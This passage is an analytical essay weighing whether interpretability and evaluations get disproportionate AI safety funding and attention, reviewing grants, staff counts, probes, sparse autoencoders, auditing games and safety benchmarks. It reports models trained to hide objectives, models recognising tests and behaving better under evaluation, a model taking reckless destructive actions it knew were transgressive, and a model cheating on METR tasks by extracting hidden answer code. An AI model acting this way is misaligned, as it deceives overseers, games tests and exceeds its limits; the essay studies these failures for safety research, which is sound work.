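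The 68% figure covers only one funder in one year, and most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks. The author spent a few hours on the analysis and sorted most grants by name alone. Open Philanthropy's next large call, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, was much broader. It took applications until April 2025 and offered $40 million across 21 research areas, which would be odd if the 68% reflected a settled preference for tests.

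A grant total may also reflect what a funder had time to assess. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical funding for a year or two, and that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. In those conditions, a themed call for proposals is an efficient way for a small team to give away a lot of money. Overworked grantmakers may favor proposals they can judge quickly, which would be an effect of legibility, but Favaloro did not say so.

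### Public money

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* has the only broad comparison of grants by research area. It assigns $96.7 million to evaluations and $1.04 million to interpretability, out of $764 million in itemised grants over the whole history of the field. Its author calculates that interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as its funding would predict at the field's average number of papers per dollar.

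The database is weak evidence that interpretability is starved of money, because its coverage is incomplete. It has only 79 grants, and it credits Open Philanthropy with $1.5 million for evaluations, although the analysis of that funder's 2024 grants found about $19 million in a single year. It also leaves out salaries at AI companies, where much interpretability research takes place. If Anthropic employed 40 interpretability researchers at a total cost of $500,000 each (an invented example), it would spend $20 million a year on them. Including one such year would cut the ratio of 37 to less than 2.

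About $76 million of the evaluation money is public funding. Canada accounts for $36.5 million, Australia for $19.7 million, the United States for $10 million and the European Union for $9.8 million. Some of these figures are announced budgets, not money spent. Canada's covers five years and Australia's covers four. They pay for government institutes that may do other work besides testing models.

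The share of funding that goes to evaluations depends heavily on how the UK's AI Security Institute is classified. The database lists about $159 million for the institute and its programmes under "field-building", while McAleese labels it an evaluation organisation. Counting that money as evaluations funding would raise the category from about an eighth of all recorded grants to a third. Neither label is quite right, because some of the money funds a programme of alignment research and the institute also does some interpretability.

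The rest of the evaluation money comes from philanthropy and industry. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, gave $10 million in 2025 for the science of evaluations. The AI Safety Fund, run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gave $9.2 million for tests of biological, cyber and agent risks. It gave the money in two rounds, the second in December 2025.

Large grants to organisations with several agendas are hard to assign to either area. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments that Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and others made to the research group during 2025. The money supports research and field-building. Assigning it all to one area would add many times the entire sum recorded for interpretability to that area's total.

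### Investors and company budgets

Venture capital should be counted separately, because investors want a return and may not care whether the work makes anyone safer. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records about $268 million in disclosed investment in safety start-ups. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million of this, nearly 50 times the total for interpretability grants in the same database. Most of the rest went to companies that sell security for AI systems. One of them, Gray Swan, raised $40 million and also does work close to evaluations.

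Goodfire's investors presumably think that somebody will pay to understand or adjust a model. They could be right even if the work has little safety value. It's also not clear that their money was available to other safety agendas. It's hard to believe that they would have put $50 million into agent foundations if Goodfire had not existed, so this part of interpretability's funding may take little from the rest of the field beyond the researchers Goodfire hires.

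The largest gap in the accounts is AI companies' internal spending. The *Shallow Review* estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large companies, but it doesn't collect funding figures. When a company assigns ten more people to interpretability or pays for a month of model testing, it adds to the reward for that area without making a grant or announcing an investment. Such spending could easily outweigh all the grants in the database.

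### Attention

Journalists and investors have noticed both areas. TIME covered the finding that Claude planned a rhyme, and Sequoia cited METR's chart. MIT Technology Review has also recognized mechanistic interpretability, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site and a weak source. These are memorable examples, and there is no comparison with the coverage of other safety research.

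Citations would be a better measure of researchers' attention, but they would need adjusting for a paper's age and the size of its field. A paper on sparse autoencoders has hundreds of potential citers each year and a paper on control has few, so two equally good papers would get different numbers of citations. The researchers behind the conference count suggest studying citation networks as future work. For now, the claim that interpretability and evaluations receive too much attention rests mostly on impressions.

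### When a share becomes a disproportion

Even if the counts were perfect and interpretability had 28% of the papers and 20% of the staff, we couldn't call either share disproportionate without some idea of what the right share would be.

Whether a research area has more than an equal share depends on how the field is divided. With the 17 subfields used for the conference papers, an equal share is about 6%, and interpretability has nearly five times that. The *Shallow Review* divides the field into about 70 agendas, of which 14 belong to interpretability and 12 to evaluations. An equal number of people per agenda would give interpretability 20% of the staff and evaluations 17%, which match the shares in McAleese's table to the nearest percent. This match shows how easily the choice of categories can produce or remove a disproportion, although it is a coincidence and agendas with more people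 are more likely to be split into several.

Each area's share also depends on who is counted. McAleese estimates that another 500 people work on governance, policy and advocacy. Including them lowers interpretability's share of the staff to about 11% and evaluations' share to 9%. The smaller total is better for a funder deciding between technical agendas, and the larger one for somebody like Segerie, who would rather see people working on coordination.

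Resolving the dispute requires an estimate of what the next researcher or dollar would add in each area, made without looking at where people already work. Headcount isn't enough, because the earlier model of agendas A and B showed that the same headcount is consistent with both a well-run field and a badly run one. Expert rankings of research areas by value are one possible benchmark, although experts may favor the work they can most easily see. The comparison also has to account for costs, since an agenda that needs large models and engineering teams will take more money than one that needs a mathematician and a whiteboard, even if a dollar does equal good in both.

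Some of the differences are so large that most of these objections don't undermine them. Only a very large error could explain the gap between 122 staff in interpretability and 8 in agent foundations, or between 657 conference papers and 9 on control. Critics have good evidence that these agendas are tiny compared with interpretability. Whether 8 people is too few depends on whether adding more would achieve anything, so defenders who think agent foundations is intractable could accept the numbers without changing their view.

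### Different rewards from different people

Interpretability and evaluations have similar staff numbers, but their rewards come from different sources. Interpretability does very well at academic conferences, and by McAleese's labels, 69 of its 122 staff work at two companies, Anthropic and Goodfire. An ambitious student can hope to publish a paper and then get a job at an AI company or a start-up, so whether the work attracts philanthropic grants may matter little to them.

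Half of the evaluation staff in the same table work for a government institute, and most of the rest work for METR, a non-profit. Public bodies and philanthropic funders supply most of the recorded evaluation funding. They often pay for a service, such as a report on a new model, and the people who write it may gain little from publishing a conference paper. This could help explain why evaluations produce so few papers per staff member.

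The claim that legibility is rewarded more than safety value therefore concerns different people in each area. In interpretability, they are mainly reviewers, students and companies, and the evidence would have to show that they favour results they can see over equally useful results they can't. In evaluations, they are officials and grantmakers who want a clear answer about a model. A minister who pays for a readable test may be overvaluing readability, or may be buying the part of safety research that a government can use.

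## What interpretability has contributed to safety

About a fifth of the staff in McAleese's table work on interpretability, and whether that is too many depends on what they achieve. Judging a result fairly requires comparing it with the simplest alternative that does the same job. If a new tool catches 90% of dangerous requests and an older one catches 88%, the new tool adds two percentage points, however striking its visualizations are. Several of interpretability's best-known results look much smaller after this comparison.

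### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

In 2022, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Their method, ROME, began with causal tracing, a technique used to search for where the model stored the fact. Researchers scramble the model's representation of the tower's name until it can no longer answer "Paris", then restore the original activations a few at a time. If restoring the activations at one layer brings "Paris" back, that layer seems to hold the fact. ROME then changes the parameters in the region where tracing tends to find facts.

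The successful edit was weaker evidence for the explanation than it first appeared. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that an edit's success is essentially unrelated to whether it is made at the layer where tracing locates the fact. The result held for other tracing methods, editing methods, models and datasets. ROME and a related method worked well on layers 4 to 9 even when tracing located the fact elsewhere. Presumably an edit at one layer can override a fact stored at another.

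The demonstration was easy to understand, and the edits worked. Developers could use such edits to correct errors or update old facts. But causal tracing added little to the editing, because someone could have found the best layer to edit without it, by trying each one. According to the 2023 paper, tracing is still a reasonable method and has taught researchers something about how models store facts.

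### Saliency maps and the edge detector

Saliency maps had already gone through a similar cycle. The randomisation test that Hendrycks and his co-author date to 2020 first appeared in 2018, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. They observed that researchers had often relied on visual appeal when developing these maps, and proposed two checks.

1. Replace the model's trained parameters with random values, starting at the output and working back towards the input. The map should change a lot, because the model is losing whatever it had learned.
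2. Train a model on images with shuffled labels. It can't learn what the images show, so its map shouldn't pick out the parts that would identify the real object.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. A model trained on handwritten digits with random labels could do no better than chance, yet many of the maps for an image of a zero still looked like sensible explanations. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses another example, in which the outline of a bird stayed visible no matter how many layers the researchers randomised.

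Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to edge detection, a simple image filter that marks outlines and needs no trained model or training data. The filter gave much the same picture as those methods, and neither picture could help a developer find out what a model had learned. For some methods, the maps before and after randomisation looked very similar, but numerical comparisons did detect a change. The checks were arguably worth more to safety than the maps, since anyone can run them before trusting an explanation. They are only a minimum, though, because a map can change when the model changes and still be wrong about the model's reasons.

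### Autoencoders after the acclaim

Sparse autoencoders became interpretability's main hope in 2024. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had made scaling them to larger models one of its two main goals. In a NeurIPS paper that year, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*) cited recent findings that autoencoders were an effective way to discover interpretable features, and offered an improved version.

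Several of the same people then tested whether autoencoders were useful. In work published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, which they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They expected autoencoders to have an advantage when the prompts changed. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the model's activations, including those that reflect accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few clean concepts should pick up fewer of these patterns.

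They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, and the test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. They measured success by the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

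The ordinary linear probe scored about 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples well. A probe on around 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had apparently lost some of the relevant information.

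Autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing flaws in the dataset. While inspecting the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt, the researchers found one for question marks and realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which helped the linear probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study over many datasets, also found that autoencoders could expose such flaws, but achieved similar results with simpler methods. Its researchers also couldn't consistently improve a set of ordinary probes by adding autoencoders to it. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they wrote that promising results "initially tricked" them, and that the improvements disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong competing method.

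Smith and colleagues did not think the probing result alone was enough to change direction. They also considered other groups' negative results on steering and on making models forget things, and found the few clear successes rather niche. They still expect autoencoders to be useful for exploring mysterious failures, but speculate that the interpretability community is "somewhat over invested" in them.

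### Good explanations of an untrained model

A feature is considered interpretable if someone can say what makes it active. Since nobody can read millions of features, researchers usually ask a language model to do it. In the standard procedure, as described by Smith and colleagues, they first show the model texts on which the feature was active and ask for a description. In a second prompt, they give it the description along with new texts and ask it to predict how active the feature will be on each. The feature scores higher when the predictions are closer to its actual activity.

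*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states its finding in its title. A transformer is the kind of network behind modern language models, and a random one has not learned anything. The result is likely because even an untrained network contains some information about which word it is processing. A feature that activates on the word "bridge" is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything about bridges.

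The score can mislead in trained models as well. Smith and colleagues imagine an autoencoder in which most features each respond to one particular pair of words, and only the small remainder reconstructs the activations. If 96,000 of 100,000 features responded to word pairs, the average score would be excellent even if the 4,000 features that matter were unintelligible. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

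Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check an autoencoder's results against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore uses synthetic data whose true features are known, and reports that autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may be easier or harder than synthetic ones, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to Claude or Gemini. But together with the results from random transformers, it suggests that readable features, the main reason for the acclaim, are poor evidence that a method has found what a model uses.

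### Probes as monitors

The linear probe, the simple method used for comparison, may be the most useful tool in this work. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well it did, and expect that developers could use probes to monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour with little extra computation. The model they studied, Google's Gemma 2, has nine billion parameters and does roughly that many multiplications for each word, while a probe on one layer adds a few thousand.

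A score of 0.999 on prepared data is less impressive on live traffic, where nearly all prompts are harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every million prompts are harmful, and that a company sets its probe at a threshold that catches 99% of those but also flags 0.5% of the rest. The probe would catch 99 harmful prompts and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of its warnings would be correct. It would still be worth having as a first filter, because a slower and more expensive check, such as a second language model reading the conversation, would have to examine about 5,100 prompts instead of a million.

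Smith and colleagues compared the probe with autoencoders, but not with a language model that simply reads the prompt. The probe's main advantage over such a model is that it costs less to run. It might also be better at detecting hidden deception, because the text may show no sign of it. Apollo Research found that linear probes also beat autoencoder-based ones at detecting deceptive behaviour, and earlier researchers had used probes to detect when a model with a deliberately planted fault was about to misbehave. Researchers had arranged for these models to misbehave, so the results are weaker evidence about how well probes would work on a model that became deceptive by itself.

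Outsiders can see a probe's accuracy figure and little else, and the probe improves safety only if a company runs it and acts on its warnings.

### The auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic ran the auditing game that Amodei describes as a sign of progress. Researchers trained a language model to exploit systematic biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four other teams of people then investigated it (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Three of the four found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

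This result was useful for auditing, and a minister could follow it. It is less clear how much credit interpretability deserves, because two of the techniques in the same study were black-box, meaning they use only a model's inputs and outputs. In the first, the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own. In the second, the auditor removes the conversation format and lets the model continue raw text. A model that has learned to keep a secret when answering questions may reveal it when writing other kinds of text.

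Four teams are also too few to compare tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that auditors differ in skill and that nobody can play the same auditing game twice, because they would already know the answer. It is therefore unclear whether a team that won with an autoencoder needed it.

*AuditBench* replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, which researchers can run as often as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of giving uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but not to others. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to confess in two ways, which made 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and succeeded if at least one of its ten guesses was right. The researchers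 repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| What the investigator could use, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, simulated user messages or choosing the first words of the reply | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts: text completion | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply | 51.6% |
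| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

White-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, helped on average with only one of the four groups of models. In this group, the easiest to audit, models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference to models that had learned from example conversations and received the same weaker training, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points when the training against confession was stronger. Across all four groups, the average change was about zero. Much of the loss came from steering towards honesty, which made models admit to faults they didn't have and led the investigator to pursue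 those faults. Without steering, the other four tools would average roughly three points better than chat alone, while the best black-box tools gained 16 to 22 points.

One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. In one of these models, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. Other tools improved on chat by more than the autoencoder did. The investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with each of two black-box tools, and in 14 with another white-box tool, a language model trained to describe activations in words.

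Readable evidence doesn't help an auditor who can't form the right hypothesis from it. In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder displayed a relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

The black-box tools had a second model to write their prompts, an advantage that isn't specific to black-box methods, and without it they did no better than chat. The researchers put a lot of work into filtering the white-box tools' output, but presenting it better or using a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might still change the ranking. The planted behaviours were also narrow. Narrow training may leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that develops gradually, so these models may have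 been unrealistically easy for white-box tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues also cite cases that favour examining a model's internals. In one auditing game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were underperforming on purpose. In another study, an agent compared a model's activations before and after a round of narrow training, and identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model. Kempf and others have since reported that simple methods using a language model are competitive at comparing two versions of a model. The case for white-box auditing seems strongest where a model can avoid misbehaving throughout the audit. In ordinary audits so far, a tool that takes little compute and asks many varied questions has usually done better than white-box tools.

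### Steering away from the test

When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness, its rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. This is perhaps the clearest case of an interpretability method qualifying a behavioural result. The finding was as legible as any test score and took little effort to obtain. A developer could try to get the same information by writing more realistic tests, but would have trouble knowing whether the model had recognised those as tests too.

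Anthropic repeated the exercise on later models. For Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing the model's representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly going along with harmful instructions and misuse, but changed other results little, as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offered two possible explanations. The first is that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests. The second is that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this in real use, and suppressing the representations disabled a safeguard.

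Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to collect real misuse attempts and see whether the unsteered model refuses them as often as it refuses the test versions. He also reports that steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, but had less effect on its unstated awareness. If so, the steered results may still understate how badly the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

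Suppressing these representations increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card, published on April 16, 2026, the day it made the model generally available. The finding did not stop the release, but it may have led to extra monitoring or changed how Anthropic trained the next model, either of which would have had some safety value.

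### What the system cards report

By 2026, analysis of model internals had become a regular part of Anthropic's system cards. The alignment assessment in the Opus 4.6 card lists three practical tools: autoencoder features, language models that describe activations, and attribution graphs, which trace how some features influence others as the model produces an answer. Anthropic kept using autoencoders after Google DeepMind had lowered their priority. Even when an autoencoder performs worse than a probe on a known task, it can suggest something that nobody thought to build a probe for.

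For Claude Mythos Preview, *White-Box Interpretability* lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic estimated which features had affected the model's behavior, which is better evidence than knowing only that they were active. The names still need as much caution as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did. A phrase like "guilt and shame" can lead readers to imagine an inner life, when the feature may mostly respond to text about wrongdoing.

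The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. Behavioural tests had already revealed the actions, but the internal analysis added evidence about why they happened, which could affect how developers fix them. Developers could teach the rule to a model that didn't know it was breaking one, but more examples of the rule might do little good if the model knew and went ahead. The finding's value depends on whether it led Anthropic to choose a different remedy.

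The same card reports that the model's awareness of being evaluated was significant and "not always verbalized". This bears on Segerie's argument that reading a model's written reasoning gives the same protection for less effort. He is right about awareness that the model writes down. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more verbalised awareness than in earlier models, and anyone can find that awareness by searching the text. But a search would miss awareness that the model doesn't write down, which is an example of the gap a commenter had pointed out to him.

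These findings are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic chose what to examine and which examples to print, and other researchers can't rerun the analysis without access to the model's parameters. The cards are legible in that a journalist can repeat their conclusions, but accepting those conclusions as correct requires a good deal of trust in the company.

It is also unclear how much analysis of model internals affects Anthropic's overall judgement. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. People could discover those incidents from what the models did, without interpreting any internal features.

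Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still rated the risk from misalignment as "low" in September 2026. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), bases its main claim about alignment on an automated audit that runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic calls this audit, which tests behaviour, its most comprehensive alignment test. Two months later, Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) still had an entry for white-box work in its contents list. He tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment remained low, but described such judgements as "a function of vibes", in which a company gathers a lot of data and then forms an impression. If he is right, even the company might struggle to say how much any one piece of interpretability evidence affected its judgement.

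### Fame and usefulness

The Eiffel Tower edit, the saliency maps and the readable features of 2024 all attracted attention because people could see at once what they seemed to show, but in each case a simpler method did about as well at a practical task. Linear probes and a steering direction from one pair of prompts are much less interesting to look at and have held up better, which is roughly what the critics would predict.

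The pattern isn't consistent, though. The auditing game was well known and useful, and the jump from 0% to 8% is easy to publicize. Autoencoders did worse than other methods at detecting harmful prompts, but they helped researchers clean the data for that experiment, and Anthropic still uses them. These results could be classified differently depending on whether a tool counts as useful whenever a company relies on it or only when it beats every method that needs fewer resources.

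Even a perfect pattern would be weak evidence with so few cases. Suppose someone compares three famous results with three obscure ones and finds that every obscure one was more useful than every famous one. If fame had nothing to do with usefulness, this would happen by chance one time in 20. That figure assumes the person chose the six results without knowing how useful they had been. People who write about interpretability, whether for or against it, choose examples they already know support their point.

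Famous results also get more scrutiny. Suppose there are 10 famous methods and 90 obscure ones, and half of each group would fail a careful test. If researchers test all the famous methods but only four of the obscure ones, they will find five famous failures and about two obscure ones, and famous methods will seem more likely to fail. To find out whether they are, someone would have to sample interpretability papers from the same year, compare each method with a simple alternative, and only then look up its citation count.

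The results are mainly useful for deciding which interpretability work should get more researchers. Probes and simple steering already work and take little effort to build, so a large team inventing better ones might add less than a few engineers putting the existing ones into use. Basic research on autoencoders seems unlikely to justify many more people, and Smith and colleagues, who had built their reputations partly on it, came close to saying so. Additional researchers would probably be more useful on problems where asking the model questions has failed, such as detecting models that underperform on purpose or recognise a test without mentioning it. Moving interpretability researchers from autoencoders to these problems could make the field more valuable without shrinking it.

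## What evaluations have contributed to safety

The safety value of an evaluation depends on whether it measures what its name suggests and whether its results change anyone's decisions. Published safety benchmarks are fairly poor at measuring what their names suggest. Companies' tests of their own unreleased models have a better record of changing decisions, although other pressures often favored the same decisions.

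### Safety scores that follow general ability

A benchmark described as measuring safety may mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) checked for this by comparing model rankings. Hendrycks, the critic of mechanistic interpretability, had the idea for the study.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as MMLU, and put all the tests on a common scale.
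2. They found the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. Each model's capability score is its value of this sum, *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂, where each *z* is a rescaled test score and each *w* a weight. This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the models.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 100%, and exactly opposite ones give −100%.

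They arranged all the safety scores so that higher meant safer. These were some of the results for models available in 2024:

| Benchmark | What it supposedly measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervision of stronger systems | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
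| TAP | Resistance to automated jailbreaks | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability.

A high correlation between truthfulness and capability scores suggests that the next, more capable model will be more truthful anyway, so one more researcher working on truthfulness would add little, even if truthfulness matters for safety. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to choose problems that will persist or get worse as models improve. But the correlation doesn't show why the scores rise together. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, in which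 case safety researchers caused part of the improvement. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since random scores would also have a correlation of about zero with capability.

Sometimes the problem comes from the scoring formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, it splits into two parts:

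Brier score = average of (*P* − *c*)² + average of *P*(1 − *P*)

Here *c* is the confidence the model reports, and *P* is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and each always reports its accuracy as its confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% between accuracy and a measure that uses just the first part.

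People also use benchmarks in ways their designers never intended. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. Some give the model enough information to answer, and the designers included these as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on the comparison questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety metric. Ren and colleagues suggest that capability work gets a safety label because a safety team published it, a company wants to look responsible, or a researcher wants a grant. This is close to the critics' charge that people get credit for visible output, but the study didn't measure how often any of these things happens.

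### Tests that share a name

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by concept and checked whether tests of the same concept ranked the models similarly. Tests of abilities such as reasoning mostly did. The correlation between two tests of the same concept was often close to zero or negative for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content.

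Tests scored the same way, such as by multiple choice or by another language model, tended to rank models alike. When Desai and colleagues estimated the effects of format and concept together, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept.

BBQ, a test of bias, also did poorly here. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ ranked the models more like reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

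Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several tendencies that have little to do with each other. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who develop safety benchmarks, similarly argues that the correct answer to a maths problem is easier to define than the correct degree of caution, which depends on context and people's values. That is a fair defence of the developers, but a buyer who sees one bias score will still take it to mean more than it does.

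The same problem affects tests of agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared four agent-safety benchmarks on models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (how many of the "unsafe" labels are right) with recall (how many of the unsafe records the model catches). If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of π and a recall of 1, which gives

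F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69 without reading anything. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower.

AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Among the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm but the worst at recognising R-Judge's harmless records, getting only 4% right. AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries and fails, so a small model may look safe partly because it is incompetent. Wang and colleagues expected tests of different behaviours to disagree, but they object to using any one of them as the overall safety score when choosing a model.

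Averaging benchmark scores doesn't solve this. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HELM Safety, which combines five benchmarks into one number that people commonly read as a measure of safety. Such scores influence procurement guidelines and pre-release testing, though researchers rarely check what the scores measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16% of 445 articles about language-model benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed rely on a single exchange with the model, although people increasingly use models as agents that take many steps.

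The critics therefore have a strong case that another general-purpose safety benchmark would add little. Existing tests of refusal already give conflicting results, and finding out which ones to trust would probably do more good than adding another. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so a researcher could fairly easily compare a new benchmark with the old ones.

### Three answers for one model

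More elaborate tests can also fail to give a usable number. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the tasks behind its graph of task lengths. The main result is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

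| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The most generous scoring gives an estimate more than 20 times higher.

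METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The number that outsiders would have found easiest to use therefore contributed little to the safety conclusion. The evaluation was worth doing anyway, because the cheating was important information about how Sol behaves.

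METR found such obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, the company would probably detect worse tendencies such as systematic power-seeking. METR also warned that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them. A sceptic could object that no test result would then reassure METR. METR answers that testing before release can't settle the question, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

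### Models that recognise the test

A model can hide its faults in a test only if it can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. Each model read 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and answered questions such as whether the conversation was more likely to come from a benchmark or from live use. On the measure that Smith and colleagues used for their probes, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1, the models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest one tested scored highest.

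In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported values of up to 0.83, but they used different transcripts, so the two sets of results don't show exactly how fast models' ability to recognise tests is growing. Li and colleagues also found that the style of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts affected the answers, which can change how models rank. They asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may never think about it otherwise. They therefore treat their results as an upper limit, assuming the models answered honestly.

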